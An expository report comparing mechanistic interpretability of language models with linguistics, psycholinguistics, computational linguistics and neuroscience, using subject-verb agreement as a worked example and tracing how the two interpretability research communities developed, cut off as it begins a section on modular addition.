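# How mechanistic interpretability relates to linguistics, computational linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience

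## The fields compared, and how each studies one sentence

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of a neural network by the computations inside it. It now mainly studies language models, which are networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Other fields started studying the same subject earlier or approach it differently. Linguists study the structure of language, cognitive scientists study how people produce and understand it, neuroscientists study the brain activity behind it, and computational linguists have analysed neural language models since about 2016.

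Researchers disagree about how interpretability relates to these four fields. Some regard it as a continuation of computational linguistics, others as a cognitive science or neuroscience of artificial systems. Some think it needs linguistics as a partner, and some call it a science of its own. The word "mechanistic" is also disputed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that many people use it in a narrower sense, for one particular set of assumptions and methods.

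One sentence is enough to see what each field is after:

> The keys to the cabinet are on the table.

The sentence is ungrammatical with "is" in place of "are". Linguists mark the ungrammatical verb with an asterisk and write the two options together as "The keys to the cabinet are/*is".

### Five questions about one verb

A theoretical linguist wants the rule that excludes "is". The verb agrees in number (singular or plural) with the head of the subject phrase, the noun on which the rest of the phrase depends. Here the head is "keys", however many words separate it from the verb. Agreement with the nearest noun would give the right answer in many short sentences, but it fails here because the nearest noun is "cabinet". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, note that the distance has no limit in principle and that the words in between often include other nouns.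 For this reason Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, treats agreement as evidence for hierarchy in syntax: phrases sit inside phrases, and the rule depends on that nesting rather than on which words are adjacent.

English shows little agreement, because apart from "be" its present-tense verbs change only in the third person singular. Chinese verbs do not change at all, while verbs in many other languages mark person and number throughout. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used this variation in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* to ask whether models handle agreement with the same internal parts in 29 languages.

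Psycholinguists, the cognitive scientists who study language, start from the fact that people sometimes say "is" anyway. The noun "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. Psycholinguists ask whether it interferes while the speaker is still planning the phrase, or only when the speaker goes back to the subject to pick a verb. They also ask whether a singular attractor causes as many errors as a plural one. If only plural nouns were marked in memory, errors should be more common after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The keys to the cabinet". *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) cites psycholinguistic studies of agreement going back to Bock and Miller in 1991. Besides counting errors, psycholinguists measure reading times, which they take as a sign of how strongly a reader expected the next word.

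A computational linguist can give a language model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. One sentence is weak evidence, because it may have been in the model's training data, so researchers use hundreds or thousands of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, usually with one grammatical and one not. Linzen and colleagues did this in 2016 with sentences from Wikipedia, and Millière explains their experiment with the sentence about the keys. Their language model, an older type than today's, chose the wrong verb in 6.78% of the easy cases. With four attractors before the verb, it did much worse than chance.

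Later models do far better. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, reports median scores above 85% for every kind of agreement in BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs on which guessing gives 50%. But a high score doesn't show how the model reached it. Gulordava and colleagues (2018) tried to rule out one shortcut, remembering which words tend to go together. They replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form, so that the sentences were grammatical but meaningless, and accuracy fell only a little.

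The design of the pairs matters too. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) paired "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet" and gave credit only when the model favoured the right verb after both. Early in training, their models favoured the singular verb every time. Such a model would have an ordinary average accuracy of 50%, but it scored below 2% on the stricter count.

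An interpretability researcher takes a model that predicts the correct verb form and looks for the parts that carry the information that "keys" is plural to the point where the model predicts the verb. The researcher then changes those parts to see how this affects the prediction.

Neuroscientists ask much the same question about the brain, but with much worse access. They can record brain activity while volunteers read "The keys to the cabinet", then train a classifier to predict from the activity at "cabinet" whether the subject was singular or plural. They can also study patients with brain lesions. If damage to some region leaves a person unable to choose between "are" and "is" while other abilities survive, the region probably contributes to agreement, but researchers cannot infer from the lesion alone what the region computes. Millière and Buckner add that, in both brains and artificial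 networks, when many units share a task, damage to a few disrupts how all the others interact, which makes it hard to attribute the loss to the damaged part.

### How a language model gets to the verb

Understanding the interpretability researcher's question requires some idea of a language model's parts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes those of Pythia-70m, a small open model, in unusual detail. Larger models work on the same plan.

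The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,304 of them in this case). "The keys to the cabinet" makes five tokens. The splits aren't based on grammar. "Uphold" is one token, while "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". "Go" is number 564 and "goes" is number 4566, so the model has to learn from text, not from the numbers, that they are forms of one verb.

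The model then gives each token its own list of 512 numbers and passes the list through six layers, each of which adds a value to each number. The numbers the model computes along the way for a given input are its activations.

A layer has two kinds of component. The multilayer perceptron, whose units researchers call neurons, works on one column at a time. Attention moves information between columns, but only from left to right, so nothing in the column of "keys" depends on the words that follow it. The model predicts the verb from the column of "cabinet", so the grammatical number of "keys" can affect the verb only if attention moves that information there.

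Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. In the "cabinet" column, each head scores the five tokens so far, including "cabinet" itself, by taking the dot product of a vector from "cabinet" and a vector from each token. It rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights in a sum of other vectors, one from each token. If "keys" gets a weight of 0.8, most of what the head adds to the "cabinet" column comes from "keys".

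At the end, the model compares the last column with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token. If the column has a component that matches the vectors for "are", "have" and "do", those verbs become more probable.

Solinsky and Pakhomov began with a guess about how agreement might work in such a machine. The subject noun's column would contain a mark for the noun's number. Some head would give the subject a high score and copy the mark to the last column, where it would turn into a mark that favours verbs of the same number. Nothing in the architecture requires a model to work this way, so the guess needs testing.

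### From probes to circuits

Researchers could start by looking for the mark with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. For the example, they would collect activations from the last column of many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", label each one by whether its subject is singular or plural, train the classifier on part of the collection and test it on the rest. If it does well, the number of "keys" can be recovered at "cabinet", but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

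Researchers can go further with a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and observe the effect on the output. When their model chose the wrong verb form, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted its activations to bring their probe's output closer to the correct grammatical number. Millière reports that the model's accuracy rose, so the activations that the probe read played a part in the choice of verb.

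The crudest intervention is ablation, which switches a component off, much as a lesion disables part of a brain. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applies a version of this to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The researchers looked for the components that work out the number of a noun that is *not* the subject, such as "cabinet". They reasoned that if the model has one general device for reading the number of nouns, removing these components should also ruin agreement with the subject, and it did so completely.

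Activation patching is more precise. Instead of switching a component off, researchers give it the activation that it had on a different input. The following example uses invented numbers. The quantity to watch is the log-probability difference

D = ln P(are) − ln P(is),

which is positive when the model favours "are" and negative when it favours "is".

| Run (invented numbers) | P(are) | P(is) | D |
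|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.40 | 0.05 | +2.08 |
| "The key to the cabinets" | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 |
| "The keys to the cabinet", with one head's output copied from "The key to the cabinets" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |

The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinets" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" again, but replaces one attention head's output in the last column with that head's saved output. D falls from 2.08 to −0.69, a drop of 2.77. If the model switched completely to its behaviour on the other sentence, D would drop by 4.16, so this one head accounts for 2.77/4.16, or 67%, of the full drop.

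The researcher chose "The key to the cabinets" as the donor sentence because its subject is singular and the noun nearest the verb is plural. A head that carried the number of the nearest noun would have pushed the model further towards "are". This head pushed it towards "is", so it carries the number of the subject. If the researcher had overwritten the column of "keys" instead, the second half of the donor sentence would have made no difference, because the column of "key" cannot contain anything about "cabinets".

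Yao and colleagues measured effects this way in Pythia-1b, a larger relative of Pythia-70m, though with sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. On average, the model favoured the right verb by 3.48. When they replaced the values of a small set of components with those from the partner sentence, the figure fell to −2.29, 83% of the way to a full reversal. When they instead set the same components to their average values, which carry no information about the particular sentence, the preference shrank to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Gidi and colleagues compare languages by calculating the same kind of fraction for one attention head at a time.

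A circuit is a set of connected components that are jointly responsible for a behaviour. Yao and colleagues describe a small one, with ten neurons in the column of the subject, one attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons in the last column. Some of those last eight raise the probability of the right verb and others lower it. The circuit is incomplete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. Yao and colleagues also picked some of the neurons by hand.

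Individual neurons are hard to study as units, though, because many respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. Many researchers therefore study features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. One feature might be "this noun is plural". The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which involves many neurons that also contribute to other features.

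A sparse autoencoder finds features without researchers having to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned set, then tries to rebuild the original. Solinsky and Pakhomov turned activations of 512 numbers into lists of 32,768 and set all but the few largest entries in each list to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. If training goes well, each remaining entry stands for something a person can recognise. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) built circuits out of such features and found that features in early layers detect the subject's number and feed into later features that promote the matching verb form.

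Solinsky and Pakhomov found entries that are active on plural nouns. When they removed these from the column of a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. The entries for singular nouns had much less influence. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark, and they got similar results in two larger models. The ten subject neurons of Yao and colleagues are consistent with this conclusion. They are highly active on plural nouns, but about as active on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns. Linguists also have to choose, in their theories of grammar, between two opposed values and a single mark that is present or absent.

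### Levels of explanation, and what counts as a mistake

The five researchers could all be right about the keys and still seem to disagree, because they explain different things. The usual way to sort this out comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three levels of explanation in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. Here, the system computes a verb form that matches the head of the subject. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations the system uses. A system might build a tree of the whole phrase and read the head off it, or it might mark the subject and copy that mark forward. The implementation level covers which physical parts, or which parts of a network, carry out the steps.

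An answer at one level often leaves the others open. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training and found that it had learned agreement after less than 2% of the steps. At that stage, two heads in layer 15 carried the number of the subject. A head in layer 13 later took over most of this role, but the model's accuracy stayed high (99.0% early on, 94.8% at the end). Someone who watched only the choice between "are" and "is" would have noticed almost none of this change.

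Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, alongside systems neuroscience. In practice the research also covers the implementation level, because researchers who claim that a model follows certain steps must also identify which heads and neurons carry them out.

Linguists also distinguish between competence and performance, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky. Competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge under the limits of memory and attention, including slips of the tongue. Someone who says "The keys to the cabinet is" may know the agreement rule. A theoretical linguist of Chomsky's school will set the slip aside as performance, while a psycholinguist will be most interested in the slip. Not every linguist accepts that the gap between competence and performance is wide,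 and much of the argument over whether language models matter to linguistics depends on how wide it is.

The distinction is less clear for a model. All the errors that Pythia-1b still makes at the end of training are in sentences with an attractor. Its circuit clearly carries the subject's number, so these could be called errors of performance, perhaps caused by other components that favor the opposite number. Millière thinks competing circuits are one of the closer analogues of human performance limits. But this explanation is weak without evidence that the components do compete, and the same standard applies to explanations of human errors. Millière and Buckner complain that linguists who attribute human errors to performance limits rarely supply independent evidence for those limits.

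Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". The models scored below chance and the people did better, but only the people had received instructions, examples and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few example sentences before each test item, a later model did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that even the trained subjects had been close to chance the first few times they saw the hardest sentences.

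### The fields side by side

| Field | Object | Central question | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical linguistics | The grammar that speakers know | Which rules allow "are" and exclude "is"? | Judgements of acceptability, comparison of languages |
| Psycholinguistics (part of cognitive science) | People speaking, listening and reading | How do people arrive at the verb, and why do they slip? | Counts of errors, reading times |
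| Computational linguistics | Language, studied with computational models | Which patterns of a language can a model capture? | Minimal pairs, benchmarks, probes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Trained neural networks | Which internal parts produce "are", and how? | Ablation, activation patching, sparse autoencoders |
| Neuroscience | The brain | Which brain activity does agreement depend on? | Recordings, decoding, lesions, stimulation |

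Fields can differ in their objects, questions, methods or institutions, and a difference in one does not imply a difference in the others. Interpretability and neuroscience study different objects but share some methods. Millière traces probes back to the classifiers that neuroscientists train on brain recordings. Interpretability and computational linguistics often study the same object, even the same Pythia models and the same sentences about cabinets, but their questions can still differ. In one paper, Solinsky and Pakhomov have two aims that could each exist without the other. They hope to extract a working theory of English syntax from a model, and they want developers to be able to debug models the way they debug ordinary programs.

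Institutions are the conferences, journals, departments and employers that affect whose work researchers read. Computational linguists have the Association for Computational Linguistics and its conferences, while the AI company Anthropic runs a website that publishes some of the best-known interpretability research. In 2024, Millière found little overlap between the two literatures on causal methods, and found that theoretical linguists almost entirely ignored experiments on language models. Two years later, Yao and colleagues drew on both literatures throughout their work.

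What counts as mechanistic also depends on who defines it. Graichen and colleagues counted any study of a model's internal dynamics as mechanistic, which covered 140 of their 337 articles, but they found that only 19% of studies intervened on a model.

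## Interpretability as computational linguistics under a new name

Computational linguists had been studying the internals of neural language models for about five years before the people who coined "mechanistic interpretability" turned from images to language. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) grant that mechanistic interpretability was new in computer vision, where it started, but argue that in language the newcomers largely continued the goals and methods of an existing field, often without knowing it.

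They call that field NLP interpretability, after natural language processing, the more applied name for computational linguistics. Both published in it before 2021, so they are partly defending their own side. They also credit the newcomers with much of the field's recent growth.

### Four senses of one word

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "mechanistic", which Saphra and Wiegreffe find people using in four senses:

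- Narrow technical: research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network gets from input to output, or at least some of them.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, meaning its activations or weights.
- Narrow cultural: any research that comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- Broad cultural: any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

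A causal mechanism here is a function that maps some variables of a system (the causes) to others (the effects). So a study that is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense has to use causal methods and look at what happens between input and output.

Four papers show how much the senses differ. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) corrected a model's choice of verb by changing its activations. Clark and colleagues (2019) found only a correlation between syntactic relations and attention in BERT, a Google language model. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) tested models using only their inputs and outputs.

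| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giulianelli and colleagues, 2018 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020 | no | no | no | yes |

Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads as their example of the narrow technical sense, and behavioural tests like Ribeiro's as an example of what it excludes. The other two rows are this report's application of their definitions.

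The 2018 study in the top row meets the narrow technical definition of "mechanistic", although it predates the term by two years and doesn't belong to the mechanistic interpretability community. This counts against the view that "mechanistic" names a method. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that community, avoided a strict definition in his 2022 guide to the field, writing that it "feels distinct" and pointing to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic there and credited it to a 2022 paper known as ROME, but he counted ROME itself as not mechanistic, even though it uses activation patching as part of a method for editing models.

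Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work, including the work on induction heads, does not meet that requirement.

The choice of sense also affects how many papers count as mechanistic. Graichen and colleagues, for example, use the broad technical sense to count mechanistic articles on syntax, and would have found far fewer using the narrow sense.

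### How there came to be two communities

In 2016 several groups published analyses of the linguistic structure that neural networks had learned, mostly in recurrent networks, the usual language models of the time. Linzen's agreement experiment was one of these. Many of the researchers had trouble finding an audience until the first BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2018, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020 the ACL gave "Interpretability and Analysis" its own track at the main conference. By then transformers, the networks with attention heads described earlier, had become the usual language models, and many more people wanted to know how they worked.

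Chris Olah's group at OpenAI started by studying image models. In March 2020 they published the first in a series of online articles about circuits in image classifiers. In that article, Olah introduced the term "mechanistic". At the time, machine learning researchers treated images as their core subject and language as an application. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

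Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps. To make one, a researcher calculates how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then highlights the pixels that matter most. The map for a photograph of a dog might highlight the ears, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. By 2020 several papers had questioned whether the maps were reliable even at identifying the pixels that matter. Olah has confirmed more than once that he chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps.

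That contrast made sense in vision but much less in language, where researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and mainly relied on probes, attention patterns and the study of single neurons. Olah's group nevertheless turned to language next. Several of its members moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they began a new series about transformers. There they defined mechanistic interpretability by comparing it to working backwards from a compiled program to readable source code. The report on induction heads followed in March 2022.

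The people who joined them often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many had come to believe that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would help reduce that risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because the findings might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed.

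Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, had also given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS brought in newcomers from 2021, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, half joking, that computational linguists later adopted the label partly because there were students who needed advisers and funders who needed people to fund.

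In 2023 the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, and the older community noticed their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained on social media that a new paper ignored about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others posted that particular results weren't new or had already appeared in print. These few posts show that people were annoyed, but we have to look at the earlier work to judge whether they had good reason.

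### The claimed precedents

Activation patching and probing are the closest matches, because both communities used essentially the same procedure.

Nanda's guide dated activation patching to 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, Vig's group within a framework called causal mediation analysis. Olah introduced his term that same year, and the move to language came later. Later surveys count this work as part of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists causal mediation on GPT-2 and a causal abstraction study of a BERT-based model, both from 2020, among the field's milestones.

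Computational linguists have trained probes on hidden activations since 2016. Recent mechanistic work also trains probes, usually linear ones, which compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Computational linguists had already found that a carelessly designed probe can seem to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones, and had developed controls for this. Researchers who reinvent probing without knowing this earlier work have to rediscover the controls too.

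One item in this part of the argument runs the other way, though. The logit lens, first published in a 2020 blog post, takes the activations at a middle layer and converts them into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer:

z = W h

Here h is the list of activations, W is the matrix the model uses at its final step, and z holds one score per vocabulary item. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the lens as an example of a probe that follows the model's own processing. But the probing paper they cite for that idea is from 2022, later than the blogger's work.

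The two communities had the same goal in studying neurons but later chose different units of analysis. Between 2017 and 2020, NLP researchers found individual neurons that tracked sentiment, syntax, bias or particular strings of words, and many of them checked their findings by intervening. They also found that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, a problem that Mu and Andreas described in 2020, the same year as Olah's group. The mechanistic community did more than the NLP community to make this problem central, and later responded by looking for features spread over many neurons. The question and some of the method came from the older work.

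The usual tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that NLP researchers also have a long-standing interest in sparse encoding, the idea behind it. They cite seven papers from 2018 to 2023 but don't discuss them. The citations show an interest, but not that any of the seven papers did what Anthropic did in 2023, when it broke a language model's activations into features that people could interpret. Anthropic's report prompted many follow-ups, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven from 2024 alone. The earlier papers don't seem to have had a similar effect.

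The loosest match is between word vectors and steering vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. Adding and subtracting these lists gave sensible results, and in the standard example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". One common way to steer a model to write more politely is to run it on polite and rude text, subtract the rude activations from the polite ones, and add the resulting steering vector to the model's activations as it writes.

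Word-vector arithmetic and model steering both assume that a direction can represent a property and that adding the direction adds the property. Researchers test the arithmetic by checking which word is nearest to the result, and they test steering by checking how the model's behaviour changes. Early critics of word vectors complained that some of the vectors' interesting properties had no connection with how a system that used them behaved.

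### What the newcomers added

Induction heads have no precedent in Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, so it's worth seeing how they work. Suppose a text mentions "Naomi Saphra" once and then, a page later, "Naomi" again, and suppose each name is a single token. A good model will predict "Saphra" even if the name never appeared in its training data. It can do this in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one attention head copies into every column a record of the token just before it. The column of the first "Saphra" now carries the information "comes after Naomi".
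2. In a later layer, another head works in the column of the second "Naomi". It searches for a column with the record "comes after Naomi", finds the one for "Saphra", and copies that token forward as the prediction.

Neither head could do this alone, because the later head searches for information that the earlier one has to write first. Researchers had already described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour in 2019. The advance was explaining what two heads do together, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say excited the older community as well. They also note that the explanation leaves some things out, such as how the model detects a repeated pattern.

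Circuits extend the idea to larger groups of components. In the best-known example from a language model, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a circuit that GPT-2 uses to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Such work aims to find a subnetwork that reproduces the full model's performance on one narrow task, which is a stricter test than showing that a component matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify this as a finer-grained version of the old project of localising behaviour. They also say that it now inspires researchers in the older community. The agreement circuits of Yao and colleagues are a good example.

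The newcomers did add something, but that alone doesn't refute the claim of continuity, since any healthy field adds something new. The contrast with saliency maps that gave mechanistic interpretability its name has also faded. Attribution patching uses gradients, the basis of saliency maps, to quickly estimate which components matter.

### Can authors' networks settle the question?

Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by the lead authors' background and ties, regardless of the papers' content. According to their footnote, a paper counts as mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated AI alignment community. It counts as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers.

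This is a reasonable way to write the history of two social groups. It also helps the argument in one way, because they didn't sort by method, so the similar methods they found on both sides aren't a product of the sorting. But they collected only matches, not cases where a paper on one side has no counterpart on the other, so their list can't show how much of the work has no match. They do mention that the older community makes more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the newer one concentrates more on circuits.

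Their history also makes "continuation" an odd word. If the newcomers hadn't read the earlier work, they arrived at some of the same methods independently rather than building on it. That supports the complaint about reinvention, and it's a decent reason to think the methods are sound or at least natural, but the two groups may still have different goals.

Even a perfect record of shared methods wouldn't settle whether mechanistic interpretability is computational linguistics under a new name. Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain recordings before anyone trained a probe on a language model, yet nobody concludes that NLP interpretability is neuroscience under a new name. The answer depends on whether the two groups ask the same questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe say they do, and mention curiosity, social responsibility and the wish for better tools as common motives. They also say that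 many on the mechanistic side worry about catastrophic risk from AI, a different motive that could lead to different questions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report another reply, that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into models than the older methods did, but they don't name anyone who made it.

A fairly simple experiment could test the distinction by removing the names, the references and the word "mechanistic" from both communities' papers and asking experienced readers to guess which community each paper came from. If they did no better than chance, the distinction would be social, as Andreas suspected in 2024 when he posted that it seemed to be mainly about the authors' social network. If they did better, it would be useful to know which features of the papers they recognized.

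### What the citation counts cover

The largest measurement of influence comes from *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024). Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues built a network of 185,384 publications from every paper at two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that cited them and the papers they cited. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom worked on something other than interpretability. Their definition of interpretability covers any research aimed at understanding the behaviour or inner workings of NLP systems, which is close to the broad cultural sense.

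The older field was doing well by this measure. The number of its papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. A random interpretability paper from 2023 has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the field, although Mosbach and colleagues had to use a fairly inaccurate classifier to guess the topics of papers from other venues. In the survey, 60% of people who didn't work on interpretability said it had given them research ideas.

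The influence had limits, however. According to automatic labels, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper. Respondents thought that NLP would still have progressed without interpretability, but more slowly. Those who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than the others did.

Mosbach and colleagues' count is limited evidence for the argument about the two communities. They acknowledge that their starting set leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's posts, where the mechanistic community published. The count therefore shows that computational linguists read interpretability research, but not whether mechanistic researchers read computational linguistics. Mechanistic work did have some influence on computational linguistics, since the influential works they discuss include Anthropic's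 2021 report, known for the term "residual stream", meaning the column of numbers that each layer adds to.

Database searches greatly undercount work on mechanistic interpretability. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability", they found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, against 1,963 from 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence". They warn that such searches miss blog posts and researchers who do this kind of work without using the term. Some of the publications they found have nothing to do with neural networks.

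### How far they have merged by 2026

In 2023 Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to the ACL's venues, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them about the divide between the two communities. Nanda conceded there that his community had stayed away. One deterrent was the ACL's rules on preprints, which it has since changed. A year later, in a talk about their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that mechanistic researchers still rarely came.

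The venues have changed faster than the researchers. BlackboxNLP devoted one of its 2025 shared tasks, contests in which teams work on the same problem, entirely to mechanistic interpretability. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, asked contestants to find circuits or to find where a model stores a particular variable, using a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced in *MIB*. Wiegreffe also co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, and Geiger's group used activation patching in 2020.

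The scoring shows how a community can turn a loose idea into something people can compete on. Let m measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer. For a circuit C in a full network N, the faithfulness of the circuit is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the preference that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a different input, and m(∅) is what remains when every component does. A circuit that does everything the network does scores 1. Contestants submitted circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and one of the two main scores measures how far f strays from 1 across the sizes, so lower is better. On the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75, the best existing methods 0.03 and the best entries 0.02.

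Arad and colleagues write that all the submissions did about as well as the strongest existing methods or better, but their results are more mixed. One entry scored 0.02 on GPT-2 (lower is better) but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, a newer model, where the best method scored 0.01 and random circuits scored 0.72. Only four teams took part, with ten methods between them, while BlackboxNLP 2025 received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers.

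Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe also found that, when the benchmark's task was to locate a variable, the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, which was an uncomfortable result for the newer community. The best method was distributed alignment search, which comes from the work on causal abstraction. The comparison wasn't quite even, because that method learns from labelled examples of the variable and a sparse autoencoder doesn't. Work on sparse autoencoders still appears at the workshop, and BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 includes another benchmark for them.

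The shared task is hard to call linguistics, though, because none of its tasks tests a rule of grammar. They were the Mary and John sentences, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and facts about cities. If interpretability is merging with the ACL community, that may reflect how much the community has broadened more than a return to linguistic structure.

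The BlackboxNLP workshop still covers linguistic topics. For its ninth edition, due in Budapest at the end of October 2026, it invited papers on sixteen topics, including mechanistic interpretability, described as reverse engineering, and the linguistic properties of word representations. Steering and decoding information from activations are listed separately, so the organisers don't use "mechanistic" for the whole field. They have also added a track for reproducing earlier results, partly because some popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, a problem familiar to computational linguists who worked on probes around 2018.

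The mechanistic community still has its own meeting. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed its third edition for ICML 2026, after one at NeurIPS 2025 that drew over 600 people. They define the subject broadly, as the study of how neural networks function. They want to hold the workshop for the sake of safety and scientific understanding, and to host a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to interpretability. They don't mention language or linguistics. However, the organisers accept work from anywhere, including papers under review at other conferences (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). They publish no proceedings, so a researcher can present a paper there and still publish it at BlackboxNLP.

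The journal *Computational Linguistics* has gone further than either workshop. In 2022 it published Belinkov's survey of probing. In June 2026 it published *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for NLP by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, which covers the field's history and sorts the research by the kind of component that researchers intervene on. Its thirteen authors include Belinkov and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Its title places it in mechanistic interpretability, but the footnote in *Mechanistic?* would make it NLP interpretability, because its first author helps to organise BlackboxNLP. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* criticises the field for having little unity, with most studies inventing their own evaluations and sharing no theoretical foundations. Many of the people Mosbach and colleagues surveyed in 2024 had said much the same about the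 older field.

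## Interpretability as a separate science of neural networks

Much of mechanistic interpretability has nothing to do with language. It began with image classifiers, and researchers have since studied the internals of networks that play chess, generate pictures or do arithmetic. This range is one argument for calling it a separate science. It would study trained neural networks, whatever they learned to do, and language models would be one kind among several.

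Interpretability also has a different aim. Many in the field want to reverse-engineer networks, which means recovering the algorithm a trained network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes this from concept-based research. Concept-based researchers start with a concept, such as grammatical number, and look for where the network represents it, while reverse engineers start with the network's parts and ask what each one does. Linguistics can supply concepts to look for, but nobody knows in advance whether explaining what a part does will involve linguistics at all.

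In the best-understood example, it doesn't.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo a number P works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 is 2, because the count starts again at 12. In general, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by P.

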